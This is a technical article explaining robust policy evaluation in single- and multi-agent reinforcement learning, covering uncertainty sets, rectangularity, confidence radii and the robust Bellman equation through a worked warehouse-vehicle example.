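# Robust policy evaluation under adversarial or mis-specified dynamics in multi-agent learning

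## Policies, models and the gap between training and use

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying things and collecting rewards. Designers seldom train an agent where it will eventually work, because mistakes there are slow and expensive. They train it in a simulator or on records of past events, and judge it by its score there. Multi-agent reinforcement learning covers settings where several agents share one environment, such as robots in a warehouse or cars on a road.

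Robust policy evaluation is a stricter way to judge a trained agent. An evaluator holds the agent's behaviour fixed and finds the lowest score it could get across a range of environments that resemble the training environment but differ from it in ways nobody can rule out. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates active research on the single-agent version to the mid-2000s.

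### One agent: the Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a single agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. Operations researchers have used it since the 1950s, at first mostly to decide how much stock to hold. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and in each state the agent picks an *action*. The *transition kernel* P is a table in which each row gives the probabilities of all possible next states for one current state and action, so each row adds up to 1. The *reward* r is the number the agent receives for a move. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent must wait for it. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the process stops and the agent receives no further reward, which according to Grand-Clément was the original interpretation.

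"Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The same mathematics applies whether the policy is a short table or a neural network with billions of parameters.

Here is a small example, which will recur. A warehouse vehicle has to deliver a load, and the direct route crosses two junctions that it shares with another firm's vehicle. It earns 10 once it has made both crossings. A collision at either junction costs 90 and ends the run. The vehicle can instead take a slow detour that avoids both junctions and earns 4. In the *nominal model*, meaning the kernel that the designers trained on or estimated from data, each crossing succeeds with probability 0.98. There is no discounting (γ = 1), which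 causes no trouble here because every run ends within two moves. The kernel has three rows:

| Current state and action | Next: junction 2 | Next: delivered | Next: collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1, cross | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Junction 1, detour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Junction 2, cross | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

### The value of a policy

The *return* of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards. The *value* of a policy in a state is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows the policy from then on:

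v(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes policy optimisation, which searches for the best policy, from policy evaluation, which computes the value function v for a fixed policy.

Summing over every possible run would be hopeless in a large problem, since the number of runs explodes. The Bellman equation gets round this by relating the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

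v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

In words: average over the actions the policy might take, then over the next states the kernel allows, and for each one add the immediate reward to the discounted value of where the agent ends up. For the policy "always cross", it is easiest to start at the end and work backwards. At the second junction the vehicle has a 0.98 chance of earning 10 and a 0.02 chance of losing 90:

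v(junction 2) = 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−90) = 8

At the first junction a successful crossing pays nothing yet, but it takes the vehicle to a state worth 8:

v(junction 1) = 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × (−90) = 6.04

A shorter calculation gives the same number. A failed run scores −90, a successful run scores 100 points more, and the probability of success is 0.98², so the expected value of crossing is 100 × 0.98² − 90 = 6.04. The detour is worth 4, so crossing is the better choice under ordinary evaluation.

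Most real problems have loops, so there is no last state to work backward from. The Bellman equation then gives one linear equation per state. A computer can solve these equations together or approximate the solution iteratively, by putting guessed values into the right-hand side and using the results as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 44 passes with γ = 0.9 and about 460 with γ = 0.99, which is one reason problems that give more weight to distant rewards need more computation.

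When the table is too big to write down, evaluators run the policy many times and average the returns. Averaging reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the model. A million simulated deliveries will average very close to 6.04 whether or not the vehicle gets through real junctions 98 times in 100.

### Several agents: the Markov game

The other firm's vehicle has so far appeared only as a 2 per cent chance of a collision. A *Markov game* models it as an agent. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 under the name "stochastic games". The states are as before, but now every agent picks an action, the kernel gives the probabilities of the next state for each combination of actions, and each agent has its own rewards. The policies of all the agents make up a joint policy.

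In a game, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so "optimal" has no single meaning. Theorists instead look for equilibria, which are joint policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Three kinds of equilibrium are relevant here.

- In a **Nash equilibrium** the agents choose their actions independently, and none can raise its own value by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.
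- In a **correlated equilibrium** a common device draws a combination of actions and tells each agent only its own part. No agent gains by switching to a different action after hearing what it should do.
- In a **coarse correlated equilibrium** an agent must decide whether to follow the device before hearing anything from it, and none gains by opting out and playing a policy of its own.

*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) explains that in finite one-shot games, every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The looser kinds are popular largely for practical reasons. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general when agents' interests are neither identical nor directly opposed, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*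 (2026).

Murphy uses the game of Chicken, which is much like two drivers meeting at a junction, to show how correlating players' actions can raise their payoffs. If both drivers give way, each gets 6. If only one gives way, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both stay on course, they crash and get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, each driver stays on course with probability 1/3, so they crash one time in nine and average about 4.67 each. Now suppose a device, roughly like a traffic light, picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own move. The average rises to 5, and neither driver gains by disobeying. A driver told to give way expects 4 from doing so and 3.5 from staying on course. A driver told to stay on course knows that the other will give way, and so gets 7 by obeying instead of 6.

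All of these definitions take the kernel as given, but a small error in the kernel can lead to a very different equilibrium and outcome. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, construct a game between a fisherman and an enforcement agency in which the state counts the fisherman's punishments, and the fisherman loses the fishing licence at the hundredth. When the single parameter governing the environment is 0.051, the Nash equilibrium they compute leads to no punishments. When it is 0.049, the fisherman ends up losing the licence. They built the example to show this sensitivity, so it is not evidence of how often real games are this fragile.

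### Two ways for the model to be wrong

The first kind of error is *mis-specified dynamics*, in which the true kernel is fixed but differs from the one in the model. The designer may have too little data to estimate the transition probabilities accurately, especially for rare transitions, which may hardly appear in the record. The world may also change after the model is built. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) cites two motivating cases, a simulator that is only reasonably close to the real problem and a model whose parameters drift over time.

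Robotics has the longest list of examples. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways simulators depart from physics. They treat flexible parts as rigid and simplify friction and contact. They rarely include the drop in battery voltage under load, so a real motor may deliver less torque than the policy relies on. The survey separates the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in one policy's performance between the two. The performance gap is the one that matters in use, and it can be small even when the reality gap is not, provided the policy does not depend on the parts of the simulator that are wrong.

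Training tends to produce policies that rely on errors in the training model, because an optimiser keeps any behaviour that scores well, even if it does so only because of an error. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting such inaccuracies. A trained policy's score in its own training model is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

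*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu et al., 2025) studies Amazon warehouses where robots carry packages to chutes and software decides how many chutes each destination gets. The paper models this as a Markov game with one agent per destination. Each agent can claim up to ten new chutes at a time and loses reward for the chutes it takes and for packages that have to go round again. The transition kernel depends on the mix of incoming packages. A policy trained on the usual mix beat the traditional reactive rules under normal conditions, but in simulation its performance fell markedly when the mix changed, even though there was no adversary.

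The second kind of error is *adversarial dynamics*, where something reacts to the agent in a way that hurts it. The distinction matters in practice because an agent can learn about a fixed world as it acts. Grand-Clément describes an agent that keeps returning to a fork with two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In the worst case, a rule without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, which gives an expected return of about 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A rule with memory can toss the coin once, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on, which gives an expected return of about 4.29 out of a possible 4.74. But if an opponent can swap the two destinations at every visit after seeing the agent's action, the agent lands in the bad state each time and gets no reward,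 with or without memory.

Other agents can cause either kind of error. From the point of view of one agent in a Markov game, the others' behaviour is part of the environment. Murphy writes out the kernel that agent i actually faces:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

Here a₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' actions, the sum runs over all combinations of those actions, and the product multiplies the probabilities that the agents' policies assign to them. If any πⱼ changes, so does Pᵢ, even though the physical environment is the same.

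Suppose a crossing at a junction succeeds exactly when the other firm's vehicle gives way. Then the 0.98 is an entry in the other firm's policy, which the vehicle's designers do not control. The other firm might install new software that gives way less often and then leave it unchanged. The vehicle would then face mis-specified dynamics, with a fixed probability that differs from the one in the model. Or the other firm's software might keep learning, and learn to move off just as this vehicle approaches because that saves time. In that case the probability drops *because of* what the vehicle does, and re-estimating it from last month's data will not be enough. A real competitor has little to gain from a crash, which damages its vehicle too, so treating it as a pure enemy will usually be too pessimistic, though it is hard to say in advance by how much.

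Simulators are particularly weak at representing people. Aljalbout and colleagues report that people appear in them as simplified agents with preset motions and a few basic reactions, and a policy may learn to exploit that simplified behaviour. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes unfamiliar partner policies, along with new tasks and altered roles, among the changes an agent may meet after deployment.

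If each crossing succeeds with probability p, the crossing policy is worth 100p² − 90, which is more than the detour's 4 only while p stays above about 0.9695. A drop of little more than one percentage point at each junction makes the detour the better choice, and the figure of 6.04 alone doesn't show how small that margin is. Robust evaluation finds how low the value of crossing can go when the policy stays fixed and the kernel varies over an uncertainty set. This set contains every kernel that the designers are not prepared to rule out.

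## Choosing which model errors to consider

Let 𝒫 stand for the uncertainty set. The *worst-case value* of a policy π in state s is the lowest value that π has under any kernel in 𝒫:

v_worst(s) = min over P in 𝒫 of v(s) under π and P

Theorists describe this minimum using an imagined player, *nature*, that picks the kernel giving the agent the lowest return. Nature need not represent a real opponent. The minimum depends heavily on which kernels the set contains. If the set is too small, it leaves out errors that will occur in use, but enlarging it too much makes almost every policy look bad.

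Most sets contain every kernel that lies close enough to the nominal kernel. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that designers must choose the shape and size of such a set. The shape depends on how they measure the distance between two rows. The size is the *radius*, ρ, which is the greatest distance a row may lie from the nominal one.

### The main kinds of set

Let p be a row of the nominal kernel and q a row that might replace it. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, work with four measures of distance:

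- *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between q and p. It equals the amount of probability that one must move to turn one row into the other.
- *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is Σ q ln(q/p), summed over the next states.
- *Chi-squared divergence* is Σ (q − p)²/p, so a given change counts for more when it affects a rare outcome.
- *Wasserstein distance* multiplies each portion of moved probability by how far it moves, and takes the cheapest way of turning p into q. It needs a distance between states, such as metres on the warehouse floor.

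These measures suit different errors. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) uses KL divergence for statistical error from finite samples, and total variation for data from a shifted or corrupted source. KL sets lose their good statistical properties once the data are corrupted, so the paper describes sets that combine the two measures. Wasserstein distance suits small displacements. If the nominal model has a vehicle stopping exactly on a mark, a Wasserstein radius of 2 centimetres covers a vehicle that always stops 2 centimetres off, or one that stops 2 metres off once in a hundred runs. Total variation does not distinguish a 2-centimetre miss from a 2-metre one.

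Other sets need no measure of distance. A *contamination set* contains every row of the form (1 − θ)p + θu, where u can be any distribution over next states. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) interprets this as an environment that follows the nominal kernel with probability 1 − θ at each step and an arbitrary kernel otherwise. This suits occasional faults, or a driver who behaves normally 99 times in 100. An *interval set* gives each probability its own lower and upper limit, and the row must add up to 1. It suits cases where someone has measured or guessed a range for each probability separately.

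Roboticists often vary physical parameters instead. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a benchmark of over sixty tasks in which testers can alter a robot's mass or torso length, or the friction and wind it encounters. In one example the torso length changes from 0.3 to 0.5. Each parameter value produces a whole kernel, so the set contains only kernels that the simulator can generate. Engineers can usually judge whether a 20 per cent error in mass is plausible, whereas hardly anyone has an intuition for a KL divergence of 0.01. However, the set excludes any effect that the simulator doesn't model. If the simulator ignores the drop in battery voltage under load, no choice of mass or friction will represent it properly.

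### Outcomes that the nominal model rules out

A set has a *support restriction* if nature cannot give any probability to a next state that has probability 0 in the nominal row p. KL and chi-squared sets have one, because their formulas divide by p and become infinite when nature's row q gives probability to a state where p is 0. The KL restriction disappears if p and q are swapped in the formula. Total variation and Wasserstein sets have no support restriction.

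Suppose the designers' records contain 1,000 crossings and no collisions, and they set the nominal probability of success to 1. A KL or chi-squared set then contains only the nominal distribution, however large its radius, so the worst-case probability of a collision is zero. A total variation set with radius 0.01 still includes a 1 per cent chance of a collision.

The next table gives the lowest probability of a successful crossing when the nominal success probability is again 0.98 and the radius is 0.01. This radius means θ = 0.01 for the contamination set and limits 0.01 above and below each nominal probability for the interval set.

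| Kind of set | Can nature reach next states with nominal probability 0? | Lowest success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Yes | 0.970 |
| KL | No | 0.957 |
| Chi-squared | No | 0.966 |
| Wasserstein | Yes, at a cost that grows with distance | Depends on the distances between states |
| Contamination | Yes, if u is unrestricted | 0.970 |
| Intervals | Only where the upper limit is above 0 | 0.970 |
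| Physical parameters | Only where the simulated physics leads there | Depends on the simulator |

The break-even point is about 0.9695, so the vehicle should cross under the total variation set but take the detour under the KL and chi-squared sets, even though all three sets have the same radius. Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii under different measures need not describe comparable errors.

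A total variation set can also allow unrealistic errors, because it lets probability move to the worst state anywhere in the model. The transition row for the loading bay can then include a small chance that the vehicle appears at the bottom of a lift shaft on the other side of the building. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, even a tiny shift makes the estimated loss infinite, as *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* notes.

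Designers can rule out impossible transitions by hand, or assume that any transition missing from the data cannot happen. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, make that assumption in some of their experiments to keep the sets from becoming too large. The assumption is risky where rare events matter, because an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 observations.

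### Errors that are linked

So far each row has varied on its own. A complete set also needs a rule about which rows can occur together.

A set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if nature can choose the row for each state and action independently. Such a set is a Cartesian product with one factor for each state-action pair. Drawing a separate ball around each nominal row produces a rectangular set by construction, as *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. In a Markov game, nature chooses a row separately for each state and each combination of the agents' actions.

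A set is *s-rectangular* if nature chooses separately for each state, while the rows for different actions in the same state may be linked. In the fork described earlier, for example, the set contains two possibilities for that state, and in each, exactly one action leads to the good state. An (s,a)-rectangular set built from the same rows would also let nature send both actions to the bad state.

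Any other set is *non-rectangular*. Sets are usually non-rectangular when one unknown physical quantity affects several states. Suppose that in the second stage of the delivery the vehicle has to slide a crate into place instead of crossing a junction, and that a failed slide carries the same penalty as a collision. The friction of the floor is unknown. On a slippery floor the vehicle brakes badly at the junction and gets across with probability 0.97, but the crate slides easily and the second stage succeeds with probability 0.99. On a rough floor the two probabilities are swapped. Either way the run succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.960, and the policy is worth 6.03.

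By Grand-Clément's test, a set of kernels is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every kernel made by using the rows of one member in some states and the rows of another member in the rest. The set in the friction example fails this test because one such kernel combines the slippery junction with the rough second stage, and no single floor produces both. A rectangular set that covers both floors must include this combination, which lowers the probability of success to 0.97², or about 0.941, and the value to 4.09. If a slippery floor made both stages harder, the linked set and the rectangular set would have the same worst case.

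*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in every position separately, although some of those positions could never occur in the same game.

The main reason to use rectangular sets anyway is that they make the worst-case value easier to compute. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming–Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only ones that always let an evaluator find this value by solving a Bellman-type equation. Without such structure, the computation can be intractable.

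In an *r-rectangular* set, every row of the transition matrix is a known mixture of a few shared distributions, which nature chooses independently of one another. This can make the model more realistic by representing common causes of errors in different rows. But when rewards don't depend on the next state, worst-case evaluation over such a set gives the same value as evaluation over a suitable rectangular set.

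### Where the radius comes from

When the nominal kernel is estimated from data, the radius can be chosen statistically. The usual method is to build a *confidence region*, a set that will contain the true kernel with a specified probability, such as 95 per cent, over repeated samples. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) proves guarantees of this type for total variation, Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared sets. Its KL construction handles the support restriction by using a uniform nominal row for any state-action pair that never appears in the data, which gives every next state positive probability.

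For total variation, a common starting point is an inequality published by Weissman and colleagues in 2003. Let p̂ be the observed frequencies after n independent observations of a row with S possible next states, and p* the true probabilities. Then

Pr( Σ |p̂ − p*| ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^S − 2) e^(−nε²/2)

With two outcomes and 1,000 observations, 95 per cent confidence requires 2e^(−500ε²) = 0.05, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 500) ≈ 0.086. Total variation is half the sum of absolute differences, so the total variation radius is about 0.043.

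This radius is large for the vehicle, because success at a junction could be as low as 0.98 − 0.043 = 0.937, well below the break-even point. Both junctions matter, so to be 95 per cent sure of the two rows together, the designers can allow each a 2.5 per cent chance of error, which raises the radius to about 0.047. They would need around 20,000 observations of each junction before they could show by this method that crossing was the better choice.

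The Weissman radius is wide partly because the inequality has to hold for every possible distribution. For 20 collisions in 1,000 crossings, the ordinary normal approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.009 either side, roughly a fifth of the Weissman radius, though without the same guarantee for finite samples. Petrik and Russell suggest that Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the variance, could probably tighten their sets. The radius also grows with the number of possible next states. With 20 next states instead of two, 1,000 observations give a radius of about 0.092. In multi-agent problems, the records must also cover every joint action, so with two agents that have ten actions each, there are 100 rows per state to estimate.

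A confidence region also covers only errors in estimating the process that produced the data. If the other firm installs new software next month, last month's 1,000 crossings cannot be used to estimate how far the success probability will move. The radius for such changes has to come from expert judgement, such as an engineer's range for friction or a manager's view of how differently another driver might behave. Huang and colleagues treat the radius as a model parameter, separate from statistical error. They use it to represent how much protection the designer wants, and do not claim that a ball around the estimated row contains the true one.

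Designers can also start from the loss they can tolerate. They increase the radius until the policy's worst-case value falls to the lowest acceptable level, and then ask whether an error of that size is plausible. For the crossing policy, with the detour's value of 4 as the minimum, the total variation radius is about 0.0105. Designers don't need to pick a radius in advance with this method, but someone still has to judge whether a drop of one percentage point at each junction could happen.

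Published experiments often use much larger radii. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* reports tests with a total variation radius of 0.6. The Weissman inequality gives a radius of that size for a two-outcome row after about five observations. Such tests can show that an algorithm works as intended, but they are a poor guide to choosing the radius for a real system.

### Whether the set must contain the true kernel

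If the set contains the true kernel, the policy's true value is at least its worst-case value. A set that contains the true kernel with 95 per cent probability therefore gives a lower bound that holds with at least 95 per cent probability. Petrik and Russell show that the bound also holds under a weaker condition, in which each row set only has to contain a row at least as bad as the true one, judged by the worst-case values of the next states.

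For example, suppose that next states A and B are each worth 5 under this policy and next state C is worth 0. The nominal probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the true ones are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The total variation distance between them is 0.3, so a set with radius 0.01 around the nominal row does not contain the true row. But the worst row in the set moves 0.01 of probability to C and has an expected value of 4.45, which is still below the true value of 4.5. This happens because the model is wrong only about the probabilities of A and B, which are worth the same.

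Petrik and Russell apply this idea with Bayesian statistics. They choose a *prior*, a probability distribution over kernels, before seeing the data, then update it with the data to get a *posterior*. Their simpler method uses the smallest ball, centered on the average posterior row, that contains the true row with high posterior probability. Their main method, RSVF, alternates between computing worst-case values and building sets large enough for those particular values. RSVF is not guaranteed to finish, but if it doesn't, the user can fall back on the simpler sets.

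They tested both methods on a single transition to five states worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated datasets of each size and a target of 95 per cent confidence. The standard confidence regions and the simpler Bayesian sets never gave a bound that was too high, so they were more cautious than necessary. RSVF's bound was too high about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. In two complete decision problems, RSVF again produced tighter bounds than the other methods, but its bounds were never too high, so even its sets were larger than they needed to be.

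These gains depend on the prior. The 95 per cent is a probability over kernels under the posterior, so it can be meaningless if the prior rules out the true behaviour of the other firm's vehicle. The method also assumes that one fixed kernel generated the data. Derman and colleagues criticise this assumption and instead update the posterior and the centre of the set after every episode. They report that their agent adapts to changing dynamics faster than robust methods with fixed sets.

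### Errors outside the transition kernel

A policy can also fail because it receives a false reading, because the system carries out the wrong action, or because the designers have specified the rewards incorrectly. Gu and colleagues let testers disturb observations, actions and rewards separately. Some of these errors are equivalent to errors in the transition kernel, so an uncertainty set can include them.

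Corrupted actions are the easiest to convert. If a fault replaces the chosen action with probability θ, the effective row is (1 − θ) times the row for the chosen action plus θ times a mixture of the rows for the other actions. This is a contamination set in which u is limited to what the machine could do in that state. The conversion works if the fault depends only on the current state and chosen action, and if the rewards are adjusted for the action the machine actually carried out.

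Corrupted observations change neither the true state nor the transition kernel. Han, Su and colleagues study teams in which an adversary shows each agent a false state from a limited set of alternatives (*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, 2022). For a *fixed* policy that reacts only to the current observation, this amounts to corrupting the action. For example, a vehicle at a junction acts as it would in an empty aisle. Han and colleagues therefore treat the adversary's search for the most damaging observations as a separate decision process.

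The equivalence no longer holds when designers choose a new policy. Methods for uncertain dynamics assume that the agent knows which state it is in, but here it doesn't. If the adversary follows a fixed rule, the problem becomes one of acting on partial information about the true state. If the rule also gives every true state a unique false label, the agents face an ordinary Markov game with the states renamed.

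Errors in rewards are simpler, because for a fixed policy and kernel the expected return is linear in the rewards. With the nominal success probabilities, crossing stays the better choice until the collision penalty rises from 90 to about 141. Designers can express uncertainty about this penalty through the kernel by splitting the collision state into two copies, one with a penalty of 90 and the other 150, and letting the probabilities of the two copies vary. A corrupted reward *signal* can mislead an agent that is still learning, but it does not affect the true return of a fixed policy. An evaluator who relies on the same signal will still get the wrong score.

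## Computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many kernels, so an evaluator cannot find the worst-case value by trying them all. If the set is rectangular, however, the row of transition probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of the others. The evaluator can then find the worst row for each pair separately and combine the results with a modified Bellman equation.

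Take the delivery vehicle again, and suppose that each row may lie up to ρ = 0.02 from the nominal one in total variation distance. At the second junction nature lowers the probability of success from 0.98 to 0.96:

v(junction 2) = 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (−90) = 6

At the first junction a successful crossing now leads to a state worth 6 instead of 8, and nature can take another 0.02 from the probability of success:

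v(junction 1) = 0.96 × 6 + 0.04 × (−90) = 2.16

The nominal value was 6.04, so an error of two percentage points at each junction removes nearly two-thirds of the policy's value. A detour that always earns 4 is now better, as it is for any radius above about 0.0105.

This comparison assumes that the detour is free of error. A total variation set also allows 0.02 of the detour's probability to move to a collision, which lowers its value to 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × (−90) = 2.12, slightly less than the 2.16 for crossing. If both routes are open to errors of the same size, crossing has the higher worst-case value until the radius reaches about 0.0204. The designers therefore have to decide whether an equally severe accident could happen on the detour before comparing the two routes.

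### The robust Bellman equation

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, let 𝒫(s,a) contain all the rows that nature can choose for state s and action a. The worst-case value of a policy π satisfies

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) min over q in 𝒫(s,a) of Σₛ′ q(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is the minimum. The minimum for one row is called the *robust backup*. It is the lowest expected value of the next state, including the reward for getting there.

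In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses the rows for all the actions in a state together, so the minimum moves outside the sum over actions:

v(s) = min over q in 𝒫(s) of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ qₐ(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here q has one row for each action. At the fork described earlier, the second equation gives the correct worst-case value of about 2.37 for the coin-tossing policy, while the first gives 0.

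Grand-Clément and colleagues credit the (s,a)-rectangular equation to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it separately in 2005, and the s-rectangular version to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

In a Markov game, an evaluator can fix the joint policy and solve one such equation for each agent. Each equation sums over joint actions and uses that agent's rewards. The kernel that is worst for one agent may not be worst for another. For example, if the dynamics can delay either of two vehicles at a junction but not both, each vehicle's worst-case value is its value when it is the one delayed. The sum of these two values may therefore be lower than the total under any single kernel.

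### Nature's side of the problem

The robust Bellman equation has the form of an optimal control problem in which nature is the one making decisions. Grand-Clément writes this problem out as a Markov decision process of its own:

- The states are the same as in the original problem.
- In each state, nature's action is to choose the rows that apply there.
- Nature's reward is the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed.
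- The next state follows the chosen rows, averaged over the actions that the agent's fixed policy might take.

A policy for nature is therefore a kernel from the uncertainty set. This step uses rectangularity. An agent in a Markov decision process can combine any action in one state with any action in another, and a rectangular set lets nature combine the kernel's rows in the same way.

Standard results about Markov decision processes now apply to nature. In particular, nature has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. If the set of kernels is closed, it therefore contains a kernel that minimizes the agent's value in every state simultaneously. There may be several such kernels, for example when two rows lead to equally bad outcomes.

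Mixing rows does not help nature against a fixed policy, because an average of several rows cannot be worse for the agent than the worst of them. If each state has a short list of possible rows, an evaluator only needs to check the rows on that list.

### Solving the equation

Since v appears on both sides, the evaluator has to solve for it. Let T be the operation that puts a guess into the right-hand side and returns the result as the next guess. Suppose two guesses, v and w, differ by at most d in any state. For any one row, the discounted expected values of the next state then differ by at most γd. The row that is worst under w gives at most γd more under v, and some other row may give even less, so Tv(s) is at most Tw(s) + γd. Exchanging v and w shows that Tw(s) is at most Tv(s) + γd.

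T therefore multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ, which makes it a *contraction*. A contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point, meaning a guess that it leaves unchanged, and here that is the worst-case value function. Applying T repeatedly is *value iteration*, and after t passes the error satisfies

maxₛ | vₜ(s) − v_worst(s) | ≤ γᵗ maxₛ | v₀(s) − v_worst(s) |

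This is the same rate as in ordinary policy evaluation, although each pass takes longer because of the minimisation. The vehicle example has γ = 1, so the bound does not help there. But every run ends within two moves, so two passes give the exact answer.

The starting guess matters if the evaluator stops early. The evaluator can start every state at the lowest possible value, which is the smallest reward divided by 1 − γ. The guesses then rise towards the worst-case value without passing it, so each one is a valid lower bound. If the evaluator starts from the nominal values, the guesses fall towards the worst-case value, so stopping early overestimates it.

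*Policy iteration* for nature works with whole kernels instead. The evaluator picks a kernel from the set, solves the ordinary Bellman equation for it, uses the resulting values to find the worst row in each state, and repeats with those rows until they stop changing. For the vehicle, a collision is already the worst outcome at both junctions under the nominal values, so the first update lowers both success probabilities to 0.96 and the second changes nothing.

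An L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes in a row, and an L∞ ball limits the largest change in any one probability. For both, with γ fixed, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* that policy iteration reaches the exact answer in *strongly polynomial* time, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations grows at most as a power of the problem's size, however many digits the probabilities have. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend such guarantees to general interval sets, weighted L1 balls and Wasserstein balls.

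Exact answers are harder to compute for other shapes. For an L2 ball, which limits the sum of squared changes, Asadi and colleagues show that deciding whether the worst-case value passes a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Whether that comparison can be done in polynomial time has been an open question since 1976. This matters little in practice, because value iteration can still approximate the worst-case value as closely as the evaluator wants.

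A difference in units matters more in practice. As Zhong and Ye note, a total variation radius of σ is an L1 radius of 2σ. If the vehicle's designers take a radius of 0.02 from a paper that uses L1 distance, the total variation radius is 0.01 and crossing is worth 4.09. If they mistake 0.02 for a total variation radius, they will value crossing at 2.16 and choose the error-free detour, which is worth 4.

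### Finding the worst row

The remaining step is to minimise over each row. Let w(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) be the worth of arriving in next state s′, and let p be the nominal row. This minimisation has a short procedure for the most common uncertainty sets.

**Total variation.** Nature takes probability ρ from the best next states and moves it to the worst one. If the best possible next state has probability of at least ρ, then

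backup = Σ p(s′) w(s′) − ρ ( max w − min w )

The maximum is over next states that are possible under p, and the minimum is over every state in the model. If the best next state has probability less than ρ, nature takes all of it and then takes from the next best. Suppose a crossing leads to an early delivery worth 20 with probability 0.01, a normal delivery worth 10 with probability 0.97, or a collision with probability 0.02. With ρ = 0.02, nature takes 0.01 from each kind of delivery, which reduces the expected value from 8.1 to 6.

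**Contamination.** If the distribution u can be anything, nature puts all of it on the worst state:

backup = (1 − θ) Σ p(s′) w(s′) + θ min w

Under a contamination set, nature removes the same fraction θ of the nominal probability of every next state, including low-value ones. The worst-case value is therefore never lower than under a total variation set with the same radius.

When each transition probability is bounded by an interval, nature first assigns every next state its lower limit. It then gives the remaining probability to the worst next state until that state reaches its upper limit, continues with the second worst, and so on.

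**Kullback–Leibler divergence.** Here nature changes every probability at once, and moving mass from the best state to the worst no longer gives the answer. The usual approach puts a price λ on divergence. For a given price, nature minimises

Σ q(s′) w(s′) + λ ( Σ q(s′) ln( q(s′) / p(s′) ) − ρ )

The solution is a row in which q(s′) is proportional to p(s′) e^(−w(s′)/λ), so bad outcomes gain probability and good ones lose it. Substituting this row back in leaves an expression that depends only on λ. By convex duality, its highest value equals the minimum that the evaluator is looking for:

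backup = max over λ > 0 of { −λ ln Σ p(s′) e^(−w(s′)/λ) − λρ }

A problem with one unknown for each next state has become a search over a single number.

For the second junction with ρ = 0.02, the best λ is about 98. The odds of a collision rise by a factor of about 2.8, and the probability of success falls to about 0.946. The table compares three sets of radius 0.02.

| Set | Success at each junction | Value at junction 2 | Value of crossing both | Value of the detour |
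|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.980 | 8.00 | 6.04 | 4.00 |
| Total variation | 0.960 | 6.00 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Contamination | 0.960 | 6.04 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
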